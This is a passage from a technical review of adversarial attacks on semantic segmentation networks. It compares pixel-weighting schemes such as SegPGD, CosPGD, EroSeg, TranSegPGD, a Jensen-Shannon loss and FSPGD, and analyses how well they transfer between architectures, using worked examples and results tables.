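where $t$ is the current step and $T$ the total number of steps. At the first step $\lambda$ is zero, so only correct pixels count. It then rises in a straight line to almost one half, where the two groups have nearly equal weights again and the attack is nearly plain PGD. Gu and colleagues also tried a logarithmic and an exponential schedule and found them about equally effective.

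Gu and colleagues compared SegPGD with the active-pixel rule on PSPNet and DeepLabv3 networks trained to resist attacks, and SegPGD did more damage for the same number of gradient computations. They ran the active-pixel rule inside PGD, without the original attack's very faint updates, so the comparison is about the choice of pixels rather than perturbation strength.

SegPGD corrects the imbalance for less time than one might expect from its formula. In a 20-step attack, $\lambda$ reaches 0.1 at step 5. By then, a fooled pixel with a probability of 0.05 pushes with a strength of $0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.095$, while a correct pixel with a probability of 0.9 pushes with a strength of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. The fooled pixel again pushes harder for the remaining 15 steps.

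### Weighting by confidence

SegPGD's split also treats nearly identical pixels very differently. Suppose there are three classes, and one pixel has probabilities of 0.50 for the true class, 0.45 for a second class and 0.05 for the third. Another pixel has 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. In the first step, the correctly classified pixel gets full weight and the misclassified one gets none, and a tiny change in the image can swap their weights.

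Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replace the split with a continuous weight, the cosine similarity between the pixel's probabilities and its true label. The label is a vector with a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere, so the cosine reduces to

$$w_i = \frac{p_{i,Y_i}}{\sqrt{\sum_c p_{i,c}^2}}$$

and the attack maximises $\sum_i w_i L_i$. The two nearly identical pixels now have weights of 0.74 and 0.67. A confidently correct pixel with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has a weight of almost 1, while a badly fooled one with 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 has a weight of about 0.06. CosPGD needs no schedule, because even badly fooled pixels keep a little weight throughout.

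Here is the eight-pixel example again under each rule, with the weights held fixed when we compute the derivative. The entry for Dense Adversary Generation leaves out the score of the assigned wrong class.

| Attack | Six correct pixels | Two fooled pixels | Total | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | −0.60 | +1.90 | +1.30 | brighten |
| Dense Adversary Generation | −6.00 | 0 | −6.00 | darken |
| SegPGD, step 1 of 20 | −0.60 | 0 | −0.60 | darken |
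| SegPGD, step 11 of 20 | −0.45 | +0.48 | +0.03 | brighten |
| SegPGD, step 20 of 20 | −0.32 | +0.90 | +0.59 | brighten |
| CosPGD | −0.60 | +0.11 | −0.49 | darken |

In a real attack the probabilities would change after each step, so SegPGD's reversal at step 11 only illustrates its schedule. CosPGD, however, would favour correctly classified pixels as long as there were enough of them.

Agnihotri and colleagues argue that the hard split makes SegPGD unstable. Over 100 steps on DeepLabv3, the difference between successive gradients kept growing for SegPGD but stayed level for CosPGD, whose gradients also changed sign less often. They prove that the cosine weight is smooth, meaning that a small change in a pixel's scores changes the weight by at most a proportionally small amount. The proof covers only the weight, so only the experiments support the claim that the whole attack converges faster.

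The published formula differentiates the whole product $w_i L_i$, including the weight. As a pixel's true-class probability approaches zero, its loss grows but its weight shrinks faster, so the product falls towards zero. An attack that maximises the product would therefore gain by making a badly fooled pixel slightly less wrong. In the three-class example, with the third class fixed at 0.05, the product peaks when the true class has a probability of about 0.41 and the rival 0.54, where the pixel is only just mislabelled. Treating the weight as a constant during differentiation avoids this, although badly fooled pixels still have very little influence.

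### Starting with the least certain pixels

EroSeg, from January 2026, also uses confidence, but to decide the order in which the attack takes on pixels. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, begin with pixels that the model labels correctly with a top probability below $\tau_0 = 0.8$. These tend to lie along outlines or in busy textures. The threshold then rises according to

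$$\tau_t = 1 - (1 - \tau_0)\, e^{-\beta t}$$

with $\beta = 0.8$. The idea is that a segmentation network uses a pixel's surroundings to correct its label, so flipping the weak pixels first should undermine the more certain ones next to them. The threshold rises quickly, to 0.91 at $t = 1$, 0.98 at $t = 3$ and 0.996 at $t = 5$, so the ordering can only matter for the first few steps. In the eight-pixel example, all six correct pixels would be above the initial threshold and below it by $t = 1$.

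EroSeg also gives object pixels a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3. Song and colleagues justify both choices with preliminary tests. Attacking only the correctly classified pixels with a confidence of 1 had very little effect, which they interpret as a sign that such pixels are stable. But the derivative $p - 1$ is zero when $p = 1$, so the attack would have had almost no gradient to follow even if the pixels were fragile. Attacking only object pixels worked better than attacking all pixels. Song and colleagues attribute this to the location of objects near boundaries and to the information they carry. A simpler explanation is that the mIoU counts background as just one of 21 classes, so shifting weight to the objects brings the loss closer to the mIoU.

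### Large gains on the source model

All these schemes beat PGD on the network used to compute the perturbation. In tests by Agnihotri and colleagues on VOC, 100 steps of PGD reduced DeepLabv3's mIoU to 6.79, compared with 2.69 for SegPGD and almost zero for CosPGD. On ADE20K, CosPGD reduced SegFormer's mIoU to 0.00 in ten steps with a budget of 8/255, while SegPGD reduced it to 0.05 after 100. Song and colleagues report that EroSeg reduced its source models' mIoU on VOC to below 3 within ten steps, outperforming PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD.

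Example images from Agnihotri and colleagues show where the last few points come from. PGD and SegPGD often turn nearly the whole label map into one class that is in the picture. If every pixel is labelled "sheep", the actual sheep pixels are still correct. These pixels have little influence on PGD's gradient because the network classifies them confidently and already misclassifies the other pixels. CosPGD gives them a high weight and flips them to another class too.

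The ranking is less clear for networks trained on attacked images. On one such network, with a budget of 8/255 and 300 steps, SegPGD lowered the score to 38.69 and CosPGD to 39.52, although CosPGD had been slightly ahead after ten steps. Agnihotri and colleagues expected the difference to shrink with more steps, since they see speed as the main advantage of smooth weights.

### What carries over to other networks

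Jia and colleagues tested SegPGD as well as PGD on their matrix of four PSPNet and DeepLabv3 networks. Averaging the VOC scores by how the target relates to the source gives this:

| Target | PGD | SegPGD | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source model itself | 3.67 | 1.67 | 2.0 |
| Same backbone, other design | 4.84 | 2.82 | 2.0 |
| Other ResNet depth | 33.32 | 32.62 | 0.7 |

Compared with PGD, SegPGD lowers the source model's score by more than half and the score of a target with the same backbone by about 42%, but it lowers the score of a target with a different backbone by only 2%. The contrast is greatest for the attack from PSPNet-Res50, where switching from PGD to SegPGD lowers the source score from 4.60 to 2.09 but the PSPNet-Res101 score only from 36.91 to 36.76. The largest gain among the eight cross-backbone pairs is from PSPNet-Res101 to PSPNet-Res50, where the target score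 falls from 31.67 to 30.44. All eight pairs improved, so the benefit is probably real, but it is too small to matter to an attacker.

Jia and colleagues also tested the correctness weighting in their method on its own, again with PSPNet-Res50 as the source. Splitting pixels into correct and fooled lowered the source model's score from 4.60 to 2.80 and PSPNet-Res101's from 36.91 to 36.38. The rest of their method weights pixels by KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output has moved from its output on the clean image.

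The results in *FSPGD* are worse for weighting, and they include CosPGD. These are the mIoU scores on VOC:

| Source and attack | Source model | PSPNet-Res101 | DeepLabv3-Res101 | FCN-VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet-Res50, PGD | 7.72 | 54.73 | 59.41 | 45.70 |
| PSPNet-Res50, SegPGD | 5.41 | 54.10 | 58.95 | 45.43 |
| PSPNet-Res50, CosPGD | 1.84 | 56.63 | 64.37 | 45.99 |
| DeepLabv3-Res50, PGD | 9.74 | 52.96 | 56.35 | 46.39 |
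| DeepLabv3-Res50, SegPGD | 7.26 | 52.05 | 56.50 | 46.23 |
| DeepLabv3-Res50, CosPGD | 1.67 | 56.82 | 61.36 | 45.94 |

CosPGD was by far the strongest attack on both source models but the weakest on both ResNet-101 targets. On Cityscapes, with PSPNet-Res50 as the source, DeepLabv3-Res101 scored 28.14 under CosPGD and 22.00 under PGD. Across both datasets and both sources, CosPGD transferred worse than PGD in ten of twelve cases. In the other two, which were attacks from DeepLabv3 on the FCN, CosPGD was ahead by less than half a point. SegPGD stayed within about a point of PGD in every case and was better in five of the twelve.

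### The designers' own transfer tests

Agnihotri and colleagues report the opposite result. In their 20-step attacks on VOC, CosPGD transferred best in both directions between PSPNet and DeepLabv3. Attacks made on PSPNet reduced DeepLabv3's score to 5.11 with PGD, 1.93 with SegPGD and 1.67 with CosPGD. From DeepLabv3 to PSPNet, the scores were 4.58, 1.77 and 1.21. They call CosPGD a significantly better attack even in this setting, but note that neither CosPGD nor its competitors are designed to transfer.

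However, both of their networks have a ResNet-50 backbone, whereas *FSPGD* paired sources with targets that have different backbones. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and they match the pattern in the matrix by Jia and colleagues.

Gu and colleagues also tested transfer from PSPNet to DeepLabv3 on VOC, using their standard ResNet-50 backbone for both. They had trained both networks on PGD-attacked images to make them harder to fool. After 100 steps, SegPGD lowered the source model's score to 9.67 and the target's to 12.38, compared with 13.89 and 15.98 for PGD. SegPGD's extra reduction was 4.2 points on the source and 3.6 on the target, so most of the gain transferred. Again, the test didn't cover other backbones.

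The only evidence that CosPGD transfers beyond a shared backbone is a set of sample images. Agnihotri and colleagues computed 100-step attacks on DeepLabv3 and applied them to the Segment Anything Model, which outlines regions without naming them. Only CosPGD's perturbations visibly damaged its masks. The researchers considered a numerical score invalid for a model that assigns no class labels. These few images can't outweigh the ten of twelve comparisons in *FSPGD*, though the Segment Anything Model is also very different from the target models there.

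### Why a better attack on the source need not transfer

*FSPGD* attributes weak transfer to the use of per-pixel predictions, which ignores the relations between objects in the image. That may explain why all three attacks transfer poorly, but it can't explain why CosPGD transfers worse than PGD, because both use per-pixel predictions.

One reason weighting helps transfer so little is that PGD alone already brings the source model's score down to 4.60, which leaves few correct pixels for weighting to target. Even if the full 2.5-point improvement had carried over to PSPNet-Res101, that network would still have scored about 34. Most of its remaining score comes from pixels that the attack has already fooled on the source model, and SegPGD and CosPGD give those pixels less weight.

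This suggests a reason for CosPGD's losses, though it is an inference rather than a finding of any of these papers. Pushing an already fooled pixel further gains nothing on the source model, but it may help fool the target. Suppose that the true class leads its closest rival by 4 units at some pixel on both networks, and that the target responds half as strongly to the perturbation as the source does. An attack that reduces this lead by 5 units on the source flips the pixel there, but it reduces the lead by only 2.5 on the target, which keeps the correct label. Continuing until the lead has fallen by 10 units on the source reduces it by 5 on the target and flips the pixel there too, without changing the source's mIoU.

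Weighting would then use the limited budget to fool more pixels on the source model, but leave each of them closer to the boundary. This is the better choice if the target has the same backbone and responds almost as strongly as the source, but if the target responds much more weakly, pushing each pixel further past the boundary matters more. That would explain why weighting helps within a backbone and why CosPGD's weighting hurts transfer between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. SegPGD's weighting would hurt less because its later steps restore most of the weight of the fooled pixels.

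The FCN results fit less well. VGG-16 is less similar to the source than ResNet-101 is, so CosPGD should do particularly badly against the FCN, but it does about as well as PGD. Perhaps almost any perturbation of that strength would cause most of the FCN's 14-point drop, so the choice of pixels makes little difference.

Overfitting could also explain the pattern. Gu and colleagues found earlier that attacks from PSPNet-Res50 began to transfer less well after about five steps. CosPGD damages the source model much faster than PGD, so after 20 steps it may have overfit more to that model. Its steadier gradients alone are unlikely to be the cause, since momentum also makes updates steadier and usually improves transfer.

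Agnihotri and colleagues measured transfer at different numbers of steps, but only from DeepLabv3 to the PSPNet with the same backbone. CosPGD's score there fell from 9.66 after three steps to 2.39 after ten and 1.00 after 40, with no sign of overfitting. Repeating the test with a ResNet-101 target would help to separate the two explanations, overfitting and shallow margins. If CosPGD transferred better than PGD at three steps but worse at 20, overfitting would be the likelier cause. If it already transferred worse when both attacks had done the same damage to the source model, shallow margins would be the likelier cause.

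## Does divergence between model outputs show which pixels will transfer?

SegPGD and CosPGD weight pixels by how well the source model still labels them. Weighting them by how likely the damage is to carry over to another network would be more useful for a transfer attack, but the attacker can't see that network. As a substitute, Jia and colleagues' TranSegPGD measures how far the source model's output at each pixel has moved from its output on the clean image, then concentrates on the pixels that have moved most. The attack lowers other networks' scores by a few points, but it is much less clear that it works for the reason they give.

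### Sorting pixels twice

The first stage splits pixels into correct and fooled, as SegPGD does, and weights them by $1-\gamma$ and $\gamma$ respectively. SegPGD changes its weights during the attack, but Jia and colleagues give no schedule for $\gamma$. They treat it as a setting that the attacker picks in advance, low enough that the correct pixels count for more.

The second stage ignores whether a pixel's label is right. With $x$ for the clean image and $x^t$ for the attacked image at step $t$, it computes the KL divergence between the source model's two outputs at each pixel $i$:

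$$D_i = \sum_c p_{i,c}(x^t)\, \log \frac{p_{i,c}(x^t)}{p_{i,c}(x)}$$

The attack then takes the mean $\bar{D}$ over all pixels and favours those above it:

$$L = \frac{1-\beta}{HW} \sum_{i:\, D_i > \bar{D}} L_i + \frac{\beta}{HW} \sum_{i:\, D_i \le \bar{D}} L_i$$

where $L_i$ is still the cross-entropy against the true label. The divergence only sorts the pixels, and the attack never tries to maximise it directly.

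Both outputs in $D_i$ come from the source model, which is given two different images. A large $D_i$ therefore shows that its output has changed a lot at that pixel. Jia and colleagues call pixels where $D_i$ is above the mean "high-transferability" pixels, but that name is a hypothesis about other networks, because $D_i$ uses no output from them.

Take two pixels and two classes, with the true class first. The attack moves one pixel from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.8) and the other from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6). Their divergences are

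$$0.2 \log\frac{0.2}{0.9} + 0.8 \log\frac{0.8}{0.1} \approx 1.36, \qquad 0.4 \log\frac{0.4}{0.6} + 0.6 \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.08$$

The mean is 0.72, so the first pixel gets the higher weight. SegPGD would weight the two equally because the source model mislabels both. CosPGD would give the second pixel more weight than the first, 0.55 compared with 0.24.

Plain cross-entropy already pushes harder on the first pixel, with a derivative of size 0.8 compared with 0.6 for the second, and the second stage widens that difference. Among fooled pixels, this stage therefore strengthens the imbalance that SegPGD was designed to reduce. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since a wider margin on the source model may help fool a less responsive target. However, the extra push would be most useful on the second pixel, which has only just crossed the boundary on the source model and may well still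 be classified correctly by the target.

### What else a large divergence can mean

Three more invented pixels show how loosely $D_i$ is tied to the success of the attack. The true class again comes first.

| Pixel | Clean output | Output under attack | Label under attack | $D_i$ | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.20, 0.80) | wrong | 1.36 | favoured |
| B | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.40, 0.60) | wrong | 0.08 | not favoured |
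| C | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.60, 0.40) | still correct | 1.18 | favoured |
| D | (0.55, 0.45) | (0.05, 0.95) | wrong | 0.59 | not favoured |
| E | (0.20, 0.80) | (0.90, 0.10) | newly correct | 1.15 | favoured |

The mean is 0.87. Pixel D is the most confidently wrong of the five, but it falls below the mean because the source model was already unsure about it before the attack. Pixel C is above the mean, although the attack hasn't flipped it yet. At pixel E the attack has accidentally corrected a mistake, and E also counts as a high-transferability pixel. Giving weight to C and E is sensible because the attack still has to fool the model at both, but that reason is unrelated to transfer.

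The clean output is in the denominator, so $D_i$ is largest where the output shifts to a class with a very low clean probability. If a pixel's output shifts entirely to a class with a clean probability of 0.0001, its divergence is 9.2. A few such pixels can raise the mean above the divergence of most pixels in the image. Splitting at the median would avoid this.

The first split of the pixels would also be close to arbitrary if the second stage ran from the start. TranSegPGD starts from a random perturbation within the budget, so the divergences at that step would measure only how much random noise changes each pixel's output. Without the random start, every divergence would be zero and no pixel would be above the mean.

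### The out-of-distribution argument

Jia and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that well-trained models have trouble with examples unlike their training data, so an adversarial image that lies further from the clean distribution should fool more of them. Because segmentation classifies each pixel, they argue that the same should hold for pixels.

The closest work they cite is *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which is about classifiers of whole images. Zhu and colleagues hypothesise that different models agree on images typical of the natural distribution of a class, $p_D(x \mid y)$, and perform poorly on images outside it. An attacker therefore needs to know which direction leads out of the distribution, and an ordinary classifier's gradient doesn't reliably give it. So Zhu and colleagues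 fine-tune the source classifier until its gradient approximates the gradient of $\log p_D(x \mid y)$. Generative models can follow that gradient to move an image towards a class step by step, and the attack follows it in the opposite direction to move the image away from the class.

Zhu and colleagues score attacked images with Energy, a standard detector of out-of-distribution inputs, and report that their attack moves images further out of distribution than PGD does on both ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. The attack also transfers better than earlier ones, which gives the hypothesis some support for classifiers, though fine-tuning could also improve transfer in other ways.

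Zhu and colleagues use "distribution" to mean a distribution over images, but in TranSegPGD, Jia and colleagues use it to mean the class probabilities at one pixel. A model's output can change greatly while the image stays within the data distribution. For example, replacing a photograph of a dog with one of a cat produces a very large divergence, though both pictures are typical. Zhu and colleagues use this in their targeted attack, which moves the image *into* the distribution of the class that the attacker wants. The model's output should then be very far from its clean output, while the image is supposed to look typical of its new class. Divergence alone therefore can't show whether an image has left the data distribution.

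Jia and colleagues don't test the claim at pixel level either. They report the mIoU of complete attacks, which shows whether the weighting helps but not whether high-divergence pixels are the ones that transfer. A direct test would take little compute. One could make an ordinary PGD perturbation on PSPNet-Res50, compute $D_i$ there, run PSPNet-Res101 on the same perturbed image, and count how often it mislabels pixels with $D_i$ above the mean and pixels with $D_i$ below it. The comparison should be between pixels with similar clean confidence, because pixels along outlines, like pixel D, have little room for a large divergence but probably change label easily on any network.

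Even clear evidence that divergence predicts transfer wouldn't fully justify the weighting. If the target model's predictions at high-divergence pixels already flip, giving those pixels more of the attack budget is wasteful. The weighting is justified only if attacking these pixels harder on the source model disrupts other models' predictions more than attacking other pixels harder would.

### How much the method gains

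Jia and colleagues ran TranSegPGD on the same matrix of four networks as PGD and SegPGD. Adding it to the earlier averages on VOC gives this:

| Target | PGD | SegPGD | TranSegPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source model itself | 3.67 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Same backbone, other design | 4.84 | 2.82 | 2.60 |
| Other ResNet depth | 33.32 | 32.62 | 31.11 |

TranSegPGD beats SegPGD by 0.7 to 2.3 points on all eight pairs with different backbones. Its average gain over PGD on these pairs is roughly three times SegPGD's, but the targets still score about 31 points, and most of the gap between backbones remains.

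The ablation separates the stages, with PSPNet-Res50 as the source:

| Stages used | PSPNet-Res50 (source) | PSPNet-Res101 | DeepLabv3-Res101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (PGD) | 4.60 | 36.91 | 38.59 |
| First only | 2.80 | 36.38 | 38.03 |
| Second only | 3.93 | 36.15 | 37.22 |
| Both | 1.55 | 34.57 | 36.74 |

As Jia and colleagues hoped, the first stage has more effect on the source model and the second has more effect on the targets. They describe the second stage's effect on the targets as large, though it is only 0.8 and 1.4 points. On PSPNet-Res101, using both stages together gains 2.3 points, compared with 1.3 for the sum of their separate gains. On DeepLabv3-Res101, both figures are 1.9 points. The ablation has no repeated runs, so it's hard to know whether a one-point difference is meaningful.

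It also lacks a control for the effect of uneven weighting itself. If the attack split the pixels at random in every step and gave one half a higher weight, the gradient would vary from step to step, which might reduce overfitting a little, much as random resizing does. A gain of 0.8 points is so small that a random split might match it. Favouring the pixels *below* the mean would be an even better control, because the hypothesis predicts that this should hurt transfer.

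Momentum alone lowers PSPNet-Res101's score to 29.71, and its gain over plain PGD is three times that of the full TranSegPGD. Adding TranSegPGD to momentum lowers the score by another 3.3 points, to 26.42. TranSegPGD gains only 2.3 points over plain PGD, so it isn't just duplicating what momentum does. On DeepLabv3-Res101, it gains 4.0 points on top of momentum and 1.9 on its own. The same combination gains about 3.4 points on each of the two ResNet-101 targets on Cityscapes.

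The benefit is usually smaller on less similar networks. With momentum on VOC, TranSegPGD gains 2.3 points on an FCN with a VGG backbone and about one point on the transformers SegFormer and Segmenter. Combined with TI, which blurs the gradients, it gains less than a point on every VOC target with a different backbone. Jia and colleagues didn't run momentum with only one of the stages, so the larger gains with momentum can't be credited to the KL rule specifically.

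### An algorithm that contradicts its description

Jia and colleagues describe the second stage as a way to refine an attack that has already worked. They motivate it with the case where every pixel is misclassified and the first stage has nothing left to distinguish. But their printed algorithm reverses the condition. It runs the first stage whenever the set of fooled pixels, $P_F$, is not empty, and moves to the second stage, which uses the KL rule, only when $P_F$ is empty.

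Followed literally, this would mean the KL rule is almost never used. Segmentation networks mislabel some pixels even on clean images, so $P_F$ is practically never empty, and the first stage would run at all 20 steps. The experiments can't have worked this way, because the first stage alone would then give the same result as both stages together. In the ablation, the first stage alone left PSPNet-Res101 with 36.38, while both stages left it with 34.57.

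The condition probably should have named the set of correctly classified pixels, $P_T$. The attack would then stay in the first stage until no pixel is classified correctly. This fits the text better but is very strict, since one correct pixel out of a quarter of a million would delay the second stage. Switching after a fixed number of steps would also fit the description of two stages. These versions are quite different attacks, and Jia and colleagues' paper links to no code that would show which one they ran.

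The paper also gives no value for $\gamma$ or $\beta$, and in its algorithm $\alpha$ stands for both the first-stage weight and the step size. Jia and colleagues list a dynamic step size among their contributions but don't describe it, and they report a constant step of 2/255 in their settings. If the step size did vary in the experiments, some of the gain may have come from that instead of the weighting.

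### A second laboratory's results

In *SegTrans*, Song and colleagues used TranSegPGD as a baseline for their own attack, which is a rare outside test of the method. They describe it briefly, as SegPGD with KL divergence added to the pixel selection. The table shows how many mIoU points each attack removed, so higher numbers mean stronger attacks. The source models have ResNet-50 backbones for the first target and MobileNet backbones for the second, and no source shares a backbone with its target.

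| Target and dataset | Source | PGD | SegPGD | CosPGD | TranSegPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+-Res101, VOC | FCN | 37.93 | 41.34 | 39.15 | 39.20 |
| | PSPNet | 39.02 | 40.14 | 41.61 | 44.16 |
| | DeepLabv1 | 36.26 | 37.99 | 43.36 | 35.83 |
| DeepLabv3+-Res101, Cityscapes | FCN | 44.36 | 45.90 | 47.63 | 46.80 |
| | PSPNet | 38.53 | 42.89 | 44.44 | 44.02 |
| | DeepLabv1 | 43.52 | 46.23 | 50.63 | 48.05 |
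| PSPNet-Res50, VOC | FCN | 23.72 | 22.68 | 28.82 | 26.69 |
| | DeepLabv1 | 24.71 | 23.54 | 21.67 | 24.56 |
| | DeepLabv3+ | 15.03 | 16.11 | 17.49 | 15.58 |
| PSPNet-Res50, Cityscapes | FCN | 18.66 | 20.68 | 20.36 | 22.58 |
| | DeepLabv1 | 20.34 | 21.04 | 20.25 | 22.26 |
| | DeepLabv3+ | 15.91 | 18.91 | 18.39 | 19.30 |

TranSegPGD beats SegPGD in nine of the twelve settings and loses in three, with an average lead of one point. On Cityscapes it always wins, by 0.4 to 1.9 points. All three losses are on VOC, where the difference ranges from a gain of 4.0 points to a loss of 2.2. The setting most like the original experiments, from PSPNet-Res50 to a DeepLab network on ResNet-101, is one of its best. Against PGD, it wins in ten settings and gains 2.6 points on average.

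A second group also found this advantage, but it is small and unreliable on VOC. On Cityscapes, the signal-to-noise ratios of TranSegPGD and PGD are nearly identical, so stronger perturbations don't explain the advantage there. For VOC, Song and colleagues list the same ratios for TranSegPGD and CosPGD in every column, so one of those rows is probably a copying error. Momentum again did better than TranSegPGD in all twelve settings, by 2.8 to 14.1 points, though its perturbations were about twice as strong.

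CosPGD has no term for transfer, yet it ties with TranSegPGD here, with each winning six of the twelve settings. It also beats PGD in ten of the twelve, whereas in *FSPGD* it lost to PGD in ten of twelve. Both studies tested transfer between different backbones, but *FSPGD* ran twice as many steps, which would fit the suggestion that CosPGD overfits sooner than PGD. The studies also used different networks, so the reversal doesn't confirm that suggestion.

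### Divergence as the loss itself

A divergence can also replace cross-entropy as the quantity that the attack maximises. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, did this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions $q_1$ and $q_2$ lie from their average $m$:

$$D_{JS}(q_1 \,\|\, q_2) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(q_1 \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(q_2 \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(q_1 + q_2)$$

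They compare the model's output on the attacked image with the true label, written as a vector with a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere, rather than with the clean output, which TranSegPGD uses as its reference. Cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability of the correct class falls, but the Jensen-Shannon loss of a pixel cannot exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

Croce and colleagues derive the gradient of this loss and prove that it vanishes as the probability of the true class goes to zero. Their formula also has a simple interpretation. With $p$ for the probability of the true class and $z_c$ for the score of class $c$, it rearranges to

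$$\frac{\partial D_{JS}}{\partial z_c} = w(p)\, \frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial z_c}, \qquad w(p) = \frac{p}{2} \log \frac{1+p}{p}$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the pixel's cross-entropy. The Jensen-Shannon attack is therefore pixel weighting in another form. Each pixel keeps its cross-entropy gradient, and the weight depends only on how probable the true class still is. The last two columns below give the size of the derivative with respect to the true class's score.

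| $p$ | Weight $w(p)$ | Cross-entropy | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.336 | 0.10 | 0.034 |
| 0.50 | 0.275 | 0.50 | 0.137 |
| 0.20 | 0.179 | 0.80 | 0.143 |
| 0.05 | 0.076 | 0.95 | 0.072 |
| 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.99 | 0.023 |

The derivative is largest at a probability of about 0.32, so the attack concentrates on pixels near the boundary. In the earlier eight-pixel example, the total derivative is −0.06, just enough to reverse PGD's step. For the two fooled pixels at the start of this section, $w$ is 0.18 at the one that has moved far and 0.25 at the one that has barely flipped. TranSegPGD also uses a divergence, but its second stage gives more weight to the pixel that has moved far.

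Croce and colleagues point out that the vanishing gradient would be a flaw in an attack on a classifier, because the attack would get no useful gradient from a confident wrong prediction. In segmentation, where there are many pixels, the vanishing gradient lets the attack shift to the other pixels without a hard split of the pixels into groups.

In attacks with full access to the network, the Jensen-Shannon loss left fewer pixels correct than CosPGD in all 18 combinations of network and budget tested. It left fewer than SegPGD in 15 and tied with it in the other three. On VOC, with a budget of 12/255 against a UPerNet (another segmentation design) trained to resist attacks, CosPGD left 56.6% of pixels correct, SegPGD 45.3% and the Jensen-Shannon attack 38.6%. Cross-entropy restricted to the pixels that are still correct left 31.5%. At 4/255, the Jensen-Shannon attack was stronger than the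 restricted cross-entropy, but by no more than half a point.

Part of this comes from a better search rather than a better loss. Croce and colleagues ran their own attacks with APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, and started each one with twice the allowed budget, which they then reduced in two stages. They ran SegPGD and CosPGD with ordinary PGD, though all the attacks had 300 steps.

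Croce and colleagues ran their transfer test with the cross-entropy restricted to correct pixels, and never tested the Jensen-Shannon loss on a network other than the source. Its weights suggest that it might transfer better than CosPGD if shallow margins limit CosPGD's transfer. The Jensen-Shannon loss pushes a fooled pixel with a true-class probability of 0.05 about twice as hard as a correct one at 0.9, while CosPGD, with its weights held fixed, pushes the fooled pixel only about half as hard as the correct one. The Jensen-Shannon attack would therefore keep pushing fooled pixels past the boundary for longer than CosPGD does, though not for as long as PGD.

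## Do attacks on features and context transfer better?

The attacks described so far all compute their loss from the source model's output. Two groups argued in 2025 that this limits transfer, because a segmentation network uses the surrounding context to correct pixels that a perturbation has disturbed. FSPGD computes its loss from features in the middle of the network. SegTrans keeps the usual loss but hides most of the image from the source model at every step. Both transfer much better than PGD, but their experiments only weakly support the idea that context is the reason.

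### The context explanation

A bicycle is easier to segment when it has a rider, and Song and colleagues build SegTrans on relations like this. If a perturbation disturbs the bicycle's pixels, the network can still use the rider above them to label them correctly. The researchers call this "tight coupling" and expect it to matter less in classifiers.

Segmentation networks use context to classify pixels. PSPNet's pyramid pooling, for example, is designed to let a nearby river help the network recognise a boat. Using context doesn't by itself explain poor transfer, because the source model uses it too and PGD still brings its score close to zero. Context can explain poor transfer only if the target uses it differently, so that a perturbation overcomes the source's context-based corrections but not the target's. PSPNet and DeepLabv3 gather context with different modules, but Jia and colleagues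 found that switching between them barely weakens an attack. The difference would therefore have to lie in the backbone, which also takes in more of the surroundings with every layer.

*FSPGD* uses "context" in a different sense. Its March 2025 abstract describes the attack as disrupting spatial relationships between objects. A fuller version of the paper argues that because segmentation networks give separate objects of the same class, such as two parked cars, very similar features, an attack repeats much the same perturbation on each one, and that this lack of variety hurts transfer. It shows a street scene in which the cars' features stay alike under PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD but become less alike under FSPGD. FSPGD's loss directly rewards making these features less alike, so the example confirms that the loss works but can't show that this is why the attack transfers.

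### FSPGD's two losses

Attacks on intermediate features come from image classification. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification Using 3D Structure-invariant Transformation* (2025) traces them to the finding that features carry over between architectures, and to an attack called TAP, which increases the distance between the features of the clean and attacked images.

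At any layer, a network describes the image as a grid of $N$ positions with a feature vector at each. Let $f_x(i)$ be the vector at position $i$ for the clean image and $f_a(i)$ the one for the attacked image. FSPGD compares vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Its external loss compares each position with its clean version:

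$$L_{ex} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(f_x(i), f_a(i)\big)$$

Raising this loss turns the features away from their clean directions. The internal loss compares positions within the attacked image, but only pairs that were already similar in the clean one:

$$L_{in} = -\frac{1}{2K} \sum_{p \neq q} M(p,q)\, \cos\big(f_a(p), f_a(q)\big)$$

Here $M(p,q)$ is 1 if $\cos(f_x(p), f_x(q))$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and $K$ is the number of selected pairs. The threshold is $\cos(\pi/3) = 0.5$, so the loss selects every pair whose clean features are less than 60° apart.

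Suppose that a layer has two channels, so that we can describe each vector by its angle, and that the image contains two cars.

| | Car A | Car B | Similarity to clean features | Similarity between the cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 40° | 50° | 1 | 0.98 |
| Both turn the same way | 70° | 80° | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| They turn apart | 10° | 80° | 0.87 | 0.34 |

The external loss is the same for both attacks because both turn every vector by 30°. Only the internal loss favours the attack that turns the cars' vectors away from each other.

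FSPGD combines the two losses with a weight that changes at each step $t$ of $T$:

$$L = \lambda_t L_{ex} + (1 - \lambda_t) L_{in}, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{t}{T}$$

With steps counted from $t = 0$, the attack uses only the internal loss at the first of its 20 steps and gives the external loss a weight of 0.95 at the last. The factor of 2 in $L_{in}$ is meant to prevent double-counting of pairs, but $K$ already counts each pair twice, so the factor only halves the internal loss. The external loss therefore has the larger coefficient from about a third of the way through the attack.

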